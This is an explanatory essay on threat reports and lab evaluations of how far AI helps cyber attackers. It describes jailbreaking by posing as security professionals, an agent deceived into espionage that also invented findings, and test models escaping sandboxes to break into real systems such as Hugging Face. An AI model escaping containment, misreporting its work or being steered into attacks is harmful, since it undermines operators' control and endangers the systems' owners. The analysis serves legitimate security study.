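# Microsoft's threat reports as evidence on whether AI helps attackers in cyberspace

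## What did Microsoft and OpenAI report, and how did Microsoft's findings change by 2026?

Microsoft sells email, office software and cloud services to organisations worldwide, and its Microsoft Threat Intelligence team tracks the people who break into them. Such teams gather information about attackers and their methods from accounts, networks, malicious software and past incidents. On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a pair of posts reporting that five hacking groups linked to the governments of Russia, North Korea, Iran and China had used large language models, which are AI systems that write text and computer code on request. Microsoft published on the subject again in March and October 2026, and by then its account of what attackers do with AI had changed considerably.

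People who argue about AI risk have cited the 2024 posts both as proof that attackers misuse AI and as a sign that they gain little from it. Both can be true, because a hacker can use a chatbot every day without becoming much more dangerous. Researchers call the gain "cyber uplift" to distinguish it from use.

### What uplift means

Cyber uplift is the improvement in what an attacker can achieve with AI over what the same attacker could achieve with the best tools available without it. For a given attacker and a given task:

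uplift = result with AI − result with the best alternative

The result can be the share of attempts that succeed or the number of attacks in a month. If it is time or money spent, the uplift is the saving. An investigator who watches a group use a chatbot sees only the result with AI, and has to estimate the result without it from the group's earlier record, from similar groups or from an experiment.

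Two analysts can look at the same operation and correctly call the uplift from AI large or negligible, depending on what they measure. Suppose a gang that knows no Thai wants to send deceptive emails to Thai officials. It sends 20 a week with a hired translator and 500 with a language model, and recipients fall for them at the same rate. The model lets the gang send 480 more emails a week but doesn't make each email more likely to succeed. A gang of native speakers would gain less, and a gang that already had good translation software might gain almost nothing.

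### How Microsoft and OpenAI found the five groups

In early 2024 Microsoft tracked more than 300 threat actors, meaning people or groups that carry out or attempt cyberattacks. Of these, 160 were nation-state groups and 50 were ransomware groups, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Over years of tracking, Microsoft's analysts learn which servers, accounts and online identities each group uses. They collected signs of language-model use on this known infrastructure and passed the leads to OpenAI. OpenAI's companion report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), describes how OpenAI then identified the matching accounts on its service and closed them.

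The search for AI use thus started from known attackers rather than suspicious requests, so it could not find a group that Microsoft had never identified. Microsoft also called the five groups a sample, which it had picked because they best represented the techniques that the security industry would need to track. Neither company said how many accounts OpenAI had closed or how many requests the groups had made. Five out of 160 is therefore not an estimate of how many state groups were using AI at the time.

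The table combines the two companies' descriptions. Phishing is sending deceptive messages to trick people into giving up access or information, and spear-phishing is phishing tailored to a particular recipient.

| Group | Government link | Reported uses of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia (military intelligence) | Research into satellite communications and radar imaging; basic scripts |
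| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding think tanks and experts on North Korea; drafting text, probably for spear-phishing; reading up on publicly known software flaws; basic scripts |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran (probably the Revolutionary Guard) | Phishing emails; code for apps and websites; questions about evading detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts and debugging; translation; text, probably for phishing |
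| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies and prominent people; fixing coding errors; a request for potentially malicious code, which the model refused |

Much of this is office work. Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to the use of a search engine, and OpenAI summarized all five groups' activity as looking up public information, translating, finding coding errors and running basic coding tasks. But some groups had more specific tasks. Crimson Sandstorm used a model to write one email that posed as a message from an international development agency and another to lure prominent feminists to a website it had built. Microsoft thought that Forest Blizzard's satellite and radar questions might relate to military operations in Ukraine, in which case the group was using the model for ordinary military research as much as for hacking.

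The two companies' descriptions differ more as the requests get closer to an actual break-in. OpenAI wrote that Crimson Sandstorm had researched common ways malware could evade detection. Microsoft wrote that the group had tried to get help developing code to evade detection and had asked how to switch off antivirus software. Microsoft also reported that Charcoal Typhoon was interested in advanced commands and deeper access to systems, which it considered typical of an attacker who is already inside. OpenAI reported nothing similar. Both versions may be accurate, but the milder one came from OpenAI, whose product the groups had been using.

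The only refusal in either post is of Salmon Typhoon's request for potentially malicious code. It is evidence that a safeguard worked once. How much uplift the refusal prevented depends on whether the group then wrote the code itself or found it elsewhere, which is unknown.

Microsoft's post ends with a list of nine AI-related techniques that the company proposed adding to the catalogues of attacker behaviour kept by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. Microsoft based the list on the five groups' cases and on "other potential misuse of AI", so it does not only record what those groups did. Four of the nine techniques, including crafting malicious payloads and bypassing security features, appear in none of the five profiles.

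Alongside the findings, Microsoft announced four principles for dealing with the state groups, online manipulators and criminal syndicates it tracks. It would disrupt their use of its own AI services, such as by closing accounts. It would notify other AI providers when it saw such groups on their systems, and regularly exchange information with others in the field. It would also inform the public of its findings and actions "as appropriate". OpenAI similarly promised to be open "when warranted". The public record of AI misuse since then consists largely of what companies have chosen to release under such promises.

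### Three conclusions of different scope

In February 2024, Microsoft reported that its research with OpenAI had "not identified significant attacks employing the LLMs we monitor closely". Readers first concluded that nothing serious had happened, but the finding covers only models that the two companies could watch. It excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run out of the developer's sight. Microsoft also gave no threshold for "significant".

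Microsoft also wrote that neither company had yet seen particularly novel or unique techniques resulting from attackers' use of AI. That could be true even if a group used AI to send ten times as many phishing emails, or to prepare each one in a tenth of the time. Looking for new techniques would miss such gains in productivity, and in the same post Microsoft described attackers as treating AI as another productivity tool.

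Only OpenAI made a claim about uplift. It wrote that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what publicly available tools without AI could already do. The claim includes a baseline, as a claim about uplift should, but its support is less clear. In the summary at the top of its post, OpenAI presents the judgement as a result of its findings. In the body, it bases the judgement on earlier tests of GPT-4 with outside security experts and says only that the five groups' behaviour was consistent with it.

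Consistency is weak support here. One would expect five groups to ask a model for simple things if it could do nothing harder, but also if they had only begun to try it out or were keeping their serious work off an American company's servers. Microsoft's wording points to early trials. It said Forest Blizzard was exploring the uses of a new technology, and it described Charcoal Typhoon's use as a limited exploration and Salmon Typhoon's as exploratory. OpenAI's baseline also fits state groups poorly, because a military intelligence unit has colleagues, money and private tools, so its best alternative is better than whatever the public can download.

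### March 2026: an accelerator in human hands

Microsoft's later statements differed in how advanced they made AI-driven malware sound. In its 2025 Digital Defense Report, executives Amy Hogan-Burney and Igor Tsyganskiy described autonomous malware and AI-powered agents as already capable of adapting their tactics on the fly, in a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. Microsoft's research team was more restrained in its March 2026 post, *AI as tradecraft*, which covered what the team had seen attackers do rather than what the software could do. The post called malware that consults a language model while it runs "experimental and uneven".

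The researchers had mostly seen attackers use language models to produce text, code and media. Attackers used them to draft phishing messages, translate, summarise stolen data, and write or repair malware. Microsoft called AI used this way a force multiplier that removes friction and speeds up the work, while people keep control of the objectives, the targets and the decision to deploy. Once inside a victim's network, attackers used AI to explain unfamiliar systems and help sort what they found. Microsoft wrote that this accelerated existing ways of working and introduced no fundamentally new behaviour.

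That is similar in kind to the 2024 finding, but attackers were using AI much more extensively. The main examples are two North Korean operations connected with remote IT workers who get hired by foreign companies under false identities. One, which Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet, used AI at nearly every step of getting and keeping a job. It used AI to generate lists of plausible names, pull the required skills out of job advertisements, tailor CVs to them, put workers' faces into stolen identity documents, and disguise accents in interviews. Once hired, the workers used AI to answer colleagues' messages and produce the code their employers expected. Few of these requests look malicious on their own. Microsoft reported disrupting thousands of accounts tied to this kind of fraud.

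Microsoft came closer to claiming uplift in its account of the other operation, Coral Sleet, than anywhere in the 2024 post. It reported "rapid capability growth driven by AI‑assisted iterative development", saying the group had used AI coding tools to write, refine and rebuild parts of its malware. Microsoft thus attributed the group's improvement to AI, but gave no before-and-after figures. Part of the evidence for AI authorship was stylistic, such as green check marks and chatty comments in the code, which can show that a model helped but not how much.

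Coral Sleet had also obtained malicious code by getting past models' safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. The 2024 post described only one request of this type, which the model refused. By 2026 Microsoft was reporting that attackers were actively trying several jailbreaking methods, such as rephrasing a request or posing as a security professional.

In its March post, Microsoft reported early experiments by attackers with agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and checking their own results without a person prompting each move. It said Coral Sleet had used agentic tools to build fake company websites, set up servers, and test and deploy its malware. But Microsoft had not yet seen attackers use agentic AI on a large scale, and it attributed this to reliability problems and operational risk.

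### October 2026: days to minutes, by familiar methods

The *Digital Defense Report 2026*, dated 1 October, covers July 2025 to June 2026 except where it notes otherwise. Microsoft had earlier described AI as just another productivity tool, but in the report's opening statement Microsoft (2026) said AI was "changing the physics of cybersecurity": attacks were taking less time, sophisticated capabilities were getting cheaper, and agents were beginning to automate more of the work. The company's web page for the report lists this first among ten takeaways and adds that the same capabilities can strengthen defence (Microsoft, 2026).

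Microsoft's most quoted finding is that AI has cut the time attackers need for several stages after the initial break-in from days to minutes. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026), an Infosecurity Magazine article, lists these stages as finding passwords and other credentials, moving between machines inside a network, and copying data out. According to the article, sophisticated attackers now need to intervene only a little in campaigns that they tailor closely to the victim.

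"Days to minutes" is best read as a description of a trend. In the opening statement, Microsoft applies the phrase to the whole "security cycle" and gives no measurement. In a companion article published the same day, *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), Microsoft wrote that portions of the attack chain are shrinking from days to seconds. Microsoft would be unlikely to use minutes and seconds interchangeably if it were reporting a measured quantity.

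*The CISO Cheat Sheet to Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2026* gives more concrete figures. A Microsoft employee wrote this summary for chief information security officers, and Microsoft (2026) posted it on its community site on 3 November. The median time from the discovery of a software flaw in the wild to a working exploit is below 24 hours. One ransomware group went from breaking in through a web-facing flaw to deploying its ransomware in as little as 24 hours. These figures show that attackers are fast, but not how much of that speed comes from AI, since practised criminals with good conventional tools can be fast too.

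According to the same summary, the report also found that volumes of AI-orchestrated activity remained low and that people still gave meaningful direction in most complex real-world intrusions. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, held that AI creates no new class of attack but greatly reduces the effort needed to find and use existing ones. Coker quotes the report's finding that none of the observed uses was a new attack method, but that the growth in scale and speed was an immediate problem for defenders.

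Microsoft's report could combine low volumes with dramatic language because the autonomous attacks it describes began only after the year it covers had ended, a few months at most before it came out. In Microsoft's chronology, AI helped to orchestrate an espionage campaign between September and November 2025, which the AI company Anthropic reported. From April to June 2026, models completed whole attack chains in laboratories, against a simulated company with no defenders. In July 2026, autonomous attacks of growing complexity appeared in the real world, starting with a ransomware extortion case that the security firm Sysdig named JADEPUFFER. Microsoft itself then saw intrusions that shared elements with that case. The attackers in these intrusions consistently got in through internet-facing services running software with known flaws.

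The absence of new methods is the only finding that Microsoft repeated in all of these publications, from February 2024 to October 2026. In 2024 Microsoft treated it as a reason to keep the risk in context, but by 2026 mentioned it almost in passing, because it was worried about changes in the time attacks take, their cost and their number. Uplift can grow without limit in those three areas even if the methods stay the same.

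### Agents at scale

The finding of low volumes was soon out of date. On 21 October, less than three weeks after the report's date, Microsoft published *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). ARTEX is an agentic framework for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government, and held it responsible for a breach at ConnectWise, which makes software that other companies use to manage their IT. Microsoft had seen no large-scale use of agents by attackers in March, seven months before it described this campaign as large-scale.

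Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that the group had been breaching organisations in government, defence, finance, energy and other sectors since September, and was trying the same techniques on hundreds more. Most of the attempts failed, but in multiple cases the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

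Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, reports another figure from Microsoft, 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. This is poor evidence of uplift, because ordinary scripts without any AI can also send sign-in attempts very quickly. The three hours are better evidence, because getting from a chosen target to privileged access takes a series of decisions that used to need a person. Measuring uplift would require comparing the three hours with the time the same group needed before it had agents. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, so a record for that comparison may well exist.

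Microsoft again explained the campaign by how much work agents could do. Attackers were adding agents to existing workflows, and the agents could work through nights and holidays and try several ways in at once. Microsoft's follow-up, *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026), described attackers using ARTEX to find application credentials that developers had left exposed online. The attackers' agents then used the compromised applications to take various further actions inside the victims' organisations. In March, Microsoft had described AI at that stage of an attack as a research assistant.

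## How have safety and policy arguments used the reports?

The February 2024 findings reached people who worry about AI risk that same month. A contributor to an online forum for effective altruists, many of whom work on AI safety, summarised OpenAI's post and called it "very tangible evidence" of kinds of misuse the field had warned about, giving the example of using language models to write targeted phishing emails.

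The findings support that conclusion. Earlier warnings had been forecasts, but this time a company reported finding hostile users and closing their accounts. OpenAI thought three of the five groups had produced text that was likely for phishing or could be used for it. It did not report whether anyone had sent the emails or fallen for them, but the forum post did not claim that anyone had. One reply raised the question of uplift without using the word. Its writer was a little surprised to see state hackers on the list, because states can already do this sort of work themselves, and wondered how many of the accounts really belonged to a state.

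Lawyers have since cited Microsoft's post for a similar purpose. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) ask when a civilian who uses AI to attack computers loses the protection the laws of war give civilians. To show that the problem is real, they cite Microsoft on Forest Blizzard, the Russian military intelligence group, and infer that the use of AI in the cyber side of the Russia–Ukraine war is "operational rather than speculative".

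Saito and colleagues slightly overstate what Microsoft reported. Forest Blizzard carries out operations and used a language model, but Microsoft did not report that anything from the model went into an operation. The paper also calls the satellite and radar research relevant to Ukrainian military infrastructure, whereas Microsoft suggested only that it might relate to the war. Little in the paper's legal argument depends on these claims. Saito and colleagues point out that Forest Blizzard is a state body and so falls outside their question about civilians. Their hardest case is a volunteer who configures a team of AI agents and leaves it to attack by itself, and for that they rely on laboratory research.

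### A sign that the gain is small

OpenAI has kept to its 2024 judgement that its models give attackers little help. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the company found no evidence of new tactics or that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. It said that one set of Chinese-language accounts had mainly sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows", such as writing phishing emails and debugging tools. By then OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and influence operations as well as hacking.

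The conclusion had barely changed, although in 2024 OpenAI had described only basic coding tasks. In 2025 it described Russian-speaking criminals who used ChatGPT to develop malware for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. They returned to the same code across many conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing. It classed part of their work as "payload crafting", a category from Microsoft's February 2024 list of proposed techniques. At that time, none of the five groups had supplied an example of it.

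How reassuring OpenAI's finding is depends on its baseline. The company wrote that the Russian-speaking group had gained nothing it could not have got from several public sources. This comparison considers what an attacker could obtain but leaves out how long it would take. If a programmer needs a month to piece together a tool from public sources and a week to do it with ChatGPT, they gain no new capability but save three weeks. OpenAI also couldn't check what the group did outside its service. Its models refused openly malicious requests, so the group asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.

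*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) similarly concludes that attackers use language models to speed up their work but, so far, rarely for novel attacks. It reviews a wider set of company misuse reports, from OpenAI (including the February 2024 post), Anthropic and Google, but not Microsoft.

"As of now" overstates how current the evidence is, since the newest of those reports dates from June 2025. In the same passage, Happe and colleagues mention two attacks from July 2026: the JADEPUFFER ransomware case, which they call the first documented ransomware operation performed entirely by a language model, and an autonomous break-in at Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Whether these attacks count as novel depends on whether the methods themselves have to be new. Microsoft saw only familiar methods in the intrusions that resembled JADEPUFFER,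 but a machine was doing work that had previously needed a person.

They also don't treat the lack of novelty as reassuring. They argue that agents reduce the skill an attacker needs and make attacking take fewer resources than defending, so attackers gain most in the short term. Quoting them on "rarely novel" attacks to show that the risk is small leaves out most of their argument.

### Two editions of the international AI safety report

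The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI by a large group of experts, makes the most careful use of Microsoft's work. The January 2025 edition cites Microsoft's February 2024 post twice in its section on cyber offence. One citation supports a list of what state-sponsored hackers had reportedly done with AI: translating technical papers, analysing publicly known software flaws, researching satellite communications, writing scripts, fixing errors and developing ways to evade detection. The list matches Microsoft's post except perhaps in the last item, since Microsoft had reported only an attempt to get help with evading detection.

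The experts cite the post again, along with a later OpenAI report, for the claim that state-sponsored attackers were exploring AI as a way to speed up the entry phase of an attack, when intruders study a network and look for a way in. Microsoft itself uses the word "exploring", but the 2024 post gives less support for the claim about speed because it has no measurements of time.

Overall, the experts judged the risk from attackers' use of AI to be growing but currently limited. They called it limited largely because of capability tests, in which models still struggled with complex tasks. They used Microsoft's findings about the five groups only as evidence that state hackers were using AI.

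In the February 2026 edition, the experts wrote that there was now strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI in their operations. For state groups, they cited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and no longer cited the 2024 Microsoft post. They instead drew on Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Reports for 2024 and 2025 in a table that lists trends in four kinds of threat alongside the evidence that AI played a part in them. The summary below includes only what they took from Microsoft.

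| Threat | Taken from Microsoft | The experts' judgement of AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Identity-based attacks rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, which "may reflect" attackers' growing use of AI | Very likely contributed |
| Influence operations | Use of AI "has picked up aggressively"; state groups increasingly use AI-made content | Likely contributed |
| Theft of data and credentials | Ransomware and other destructive attacks rose by 87%, attempts at credential theft by 23% | Apparently limited, and likely secondary to other factors |
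| Developing attacks | Attackers are quicker to exploit newly disclosed flaws | Appears to have contributed, but likely secondary to other factors |

Microsoft's percentages count attacks whether or not the attackers used AI. They can show that a threat grew but not why, and the experts mostly treat them that way. However, the table lists Microsoft's remark that the 32% rise "may reflect" the use of AI under the words "confirmed use of AI systems in real operations". A quotation from the security firm CrowdStrike in the same cell supports that description, but Microsoft's tentative remark does not.

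The experts were most confident about AI's role in phishing and influence operations. They had included phishing only for comparison, since attacks that work by deceiving people were outside the section's scope. They thought other factors mattered more in break-ins and malware, which the section is about. But they added that some of the people stealing data and credentials would probably not have launched their attacks without AI. The uplift is large for those people, even if they account for a small part of the total.

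The experts left open whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, because a recorded rise could also come from better detection. They wrote that nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack, in which AI carries out every stage. JADEPUFFER made that statement out of date five months later.

### Policy documents that use other evidence

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, published a report on open-weight models. Its discussion of cyberattacks, in the chapter *Public Safety*, relies on a January 2024 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. It cites neither Microsoft's post nor OpenAI's.

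NTIA asked about marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what already exists without it. Here that meant comparing a world where anyone can download powerful models with one where attackers have only closed models and ordinary hacking tools. NTIA cited Kapoor and colleagues for two reasons to think the difference may be small. Attackers already have free online access to established attack tools and to models that detect software flaws. Attackers whose methods already work also may not want to spend time and money rebuilding them around open models.

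NTIA concluded that the marginal cyber risk from open weights "remains unclear" and probably varies with the type of attack and the attacker's existing abilities. It thought that open weights might help attackers most with phishing and similar deception in the near term.

Microsoft's post would not have settled the matter, because the accounts that OpenAI closed were on its own hosted service. If anything, the five groups support the point about existing alternatives, since they got access to a capable model without open weights. NTIA did cite a more relevant case, in which attackers may have used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to help them steal employees' login details. The argument that hackers won't bother to change their methods has become much less convincing. By 2026 Microsoft was describing groups that used AI throughout their work, though it did not establish how much open-weight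 models had contributed.

Two years after the NTIA report, testimony to Congress treated misuse as established without using Microsoft's findings. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose six member companies include Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony to a House subcommittee in June, Meserole (2026) said that "the threat is real", citing two 2025 threat reports, one from Google and one from Anthropic. The testimony mentions Microsoft only as a member of the Forum and as the maker of a tool for finding software flaws.

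Google and Anthropic probably offered stronger examples. Meserole cites them for state-linked groups that used agents from surveying a target through to stealing its data, malware that called on a model while it ran, and unsophisticated criminals who sold ransomware written by AI. The five groups of 2024 had done nothing as striking. Meserole also urged Congress to strengthen the existing channels through which AI companies and the government share threat information. The testimony does not mention that Microsoft and OpenAI had given an early demonstration of such sharing in 2024.

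### The case for monitored access

OpenAI's closure of the accounts in 2024 can also support the argument that developers should offer their most capable models only as a hosted service, where they can watch for misuse and stop it. OpenAI could cut the groups off because they were using a model on its servers. If they had downloaded an open-weight model, its developer would have had no account to close and no record of their requests.

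Neither company drew this conclusion in its 2024 post, so it is an inference from the findings. Others have made the observations that support it. NTIA observed that a provider can screen what users send to a hosted model, but that such measures do not work reliably once the weights are public. It added that nobody can feasibly reverse a release, and cited an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety features from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

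Happe and colleagues recommend that developers keep models with offensive cyber capabilities closed and verify who their customers are, although they otherwise favour open weights. They build on the earlier proposal of structured access, under which people can use dangerous capabilities only through an interface that the provider monitors and controls. They treat the companies' misuse reports as a difficulty for this proposal, because the reports show attackers getting around the safeguards on hosted models.

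The closures are fairly weak support. They show that a provider can remove users it has identified, but in 2024 OpenAI had Microsoft's leads to work from. Users who lose an account can also come back or go elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an influence operation it had banned, probably Russian, had returned. It also linked an operation it had disrupted in 2024 to one that Anthropic later found on its own service. The users of the Chinese-language accounts had asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead.

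This argument is also in tension with the claim that attackers gain little. If a hosted model helps only slightly more than public tools, closing an account removes only that slight advantage. Someone who cites the 2024 posts for both points needs a further assumption, such as that future models will help attackers much more. They must also assume that hosted models will stay well ahead of the ones attackers can run themselves. According to Happe and colleagues, autonomous hacking until recently required the leading hosted models, but newer research suggests that small models can achieve competitive results.

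Monitoring also gives providers information about how attackers use AI, a benefit that doesn't depend on uplift. OpenAI could describe what the five groups had asked for because it had their requests. In the 2026 edition of the international report, the experts noted that malware that calls a hosted model is easy to disrupt, since the provider can suspend the account behind it. They also warned that attackers with capable open-weight models can use AI offline, where no one can oversee it.

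Restrictions on hosted models can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Happe and colleagues, Hugging Face wanted to investigate the break-in with Anthropic's Opus, but the model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

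## How do the reports compare with government assessments and laboratory tests?

Microsoft's reports cover detected attackers. People also use three other kinds of evidence to judge how much AI helps attackers. Capability evaluations test what a model can do on chosen tasks under controlled conditions. In intelligence assessments, government experts judge a threat and usually forecast how it will develop. Uplift studies are experiments that compare people working with AI to similar people working without it.

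An uplift study comes closest to answering whether AI helps attackers, because it measures how people perform with and without AI. The laboratory results discussed here come from capability evaluations, in which testers gave a model a target and let it work alone. The testers learned what the model could do, but not how much it would add to a particular hacker's abilities.

Many of the assessments come from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. According to the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the agency combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Outsiders can't check the classified intelligence. The industry knowledge may include findings from companies like Microsoft, so agreement between Microsoft and the NCSC may be weaker confirmation than it looks.

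### Early 2024: two judgements from one company

OpenAI based its February 2024 judgement on tests of GPT-4 and records of the five groups' requests, both of which it supplied itself. Microsoft contributed leads and its own reading of the activity, but it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was hardly disinterested. The judgement may still have been right, but the tests and the misuse findings shouldn't count as two independent confirmations of it.

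The tests may also have understated what GPT-4 could do. A model scores below its real ability if testers do a poor job of drawing that ability out, which they call "elicitation". In their history of AI hacking tools, Happe and colleagues write that GPT-4 already showed potential for hacking in 2023, but that connecting models to other software was tedious and prompting techniques were immature. OpenAI's post gave the tests' result in one sentence, without scores.

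The NCSC's assessment of January 2024 was the most independent of the three judgements, because the NCSC draws on all its sources for such assessments and published this one about three weeks before the two companies' posts. It was also more worrying, and Infosecurity Magazine covered it under the headline "AI Set to Supercharge Ransomware Threat, Says NCSC". A warning about the future is compatible with a finding that attackers had so far gained little, but it means that not all the early evidence was reassuring.

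### An espionage campaign and half a simulated attack

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its coding agent, and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the operators built software to direct the agent and deceived it into treating the work as defensive security testing. The agent studied the targets, broke in, moved through their networks and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in at only a few decision points, and AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

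That percentage is a share of the labour, not a measure of uplift. A state group with enough skilled staff might have done the same work by hand, only more slowly. The campaign also broke into only a small number of its roughly thirty targets. Outside analysts noted that the tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, and that the orchestration and volume were what was new. The agent also overstated its findings and invented some, so the operators had to check its work.

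In March 2026, four months after Anthropic disclosed the campaign, Microsoft had not seen attackers use agents on a large scale. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic described one campaign on its own service, whereas Microsoft was judging how common such use was. Microsoft attributed the slow uptake partly to reliability problems, and an agent that makes up results is a good example of one.

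Test results that the NCSC published the same month were consistent with this. As in the Anthropic case, AI could do much of an attack but not yet all of it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the best public models could now get through over half of a lifelike simulated attack on a company, whereas the best models of a year and a half earlier had barely got started. A full attempt cost about £65. But no public model completed the attack, and performance fell sharply when a model had to manage several processes at once.

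### Complete attacks in the laboratory

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

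OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed the range too, in 2 of 10 attempts according to gentic.news and 3 of 10 according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's report in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had doubled the earlier one's score. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial range the earlier one had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

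AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI planted no route for the models to find. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to build and that the newer model's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

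| Simulated network | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Tests of separate skills would not have predicted the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on individual network-attack tasks of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, where a model has to string many such tasks together.

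These results go far beyond the "limited, incremental" capabilities OpenAI described in 2024. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or devise and carry out new kinds of end-to-end attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch, having rated no earlier model above High, the level below. According to Constantin, AISI said that its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. OpenAI had little outside corroboration when it judged its own product in 2024, but by late 2026 a government tester supported its assessment.

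Irregular's result is harder to reconcile with the rating. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's range was also hardened, in that it followed many good defensive practices. Hardened targets vary in difficulty, so the results can both be true if Irregular's toughest targets were harder than AISI's.

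### Do tests without defenders exaggerate the danger?

AISI acknowledges that its ranges are easier than real networks. The Last Ones has no defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* lists similar limits for Zero Energy: nobody monitors the range or responds to attacks, it is smaller than most company networks, and it has no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

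The lack of defenders matters because models seem to have improved least at stealth. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra was better at everything else Irregular compared in those short tasks. The NCSC has also found AI-driven attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect. An alert security team would probably have interrupted some of the runs that AISI counts as complete solutions.

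The tests may also understate the danger. AISI limited each attempt on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more could expect to get further. Test results also go out of date quickly. Happe and colleagues report that one existing hacking tool became 16 to 25 times more successful with the generation of models released around November 2025. Attackers who already have such tools can gain a lot just by switching to a new model.

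Some models have also accidentally broken into real systems during tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. The most prominent case was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the models got out of what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment, obtained credentials and identified a previously unknown flaw.

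These accidents are better evidence about real networks than any simulation. They show that the models' skills carry over to real networks, though mostly against poor security, since most of the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The NCSC judges the risk similarly. It thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its standards. It expects defenders could detect such attacks, though detection helps only if they respond in time.

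### Better than which tools?

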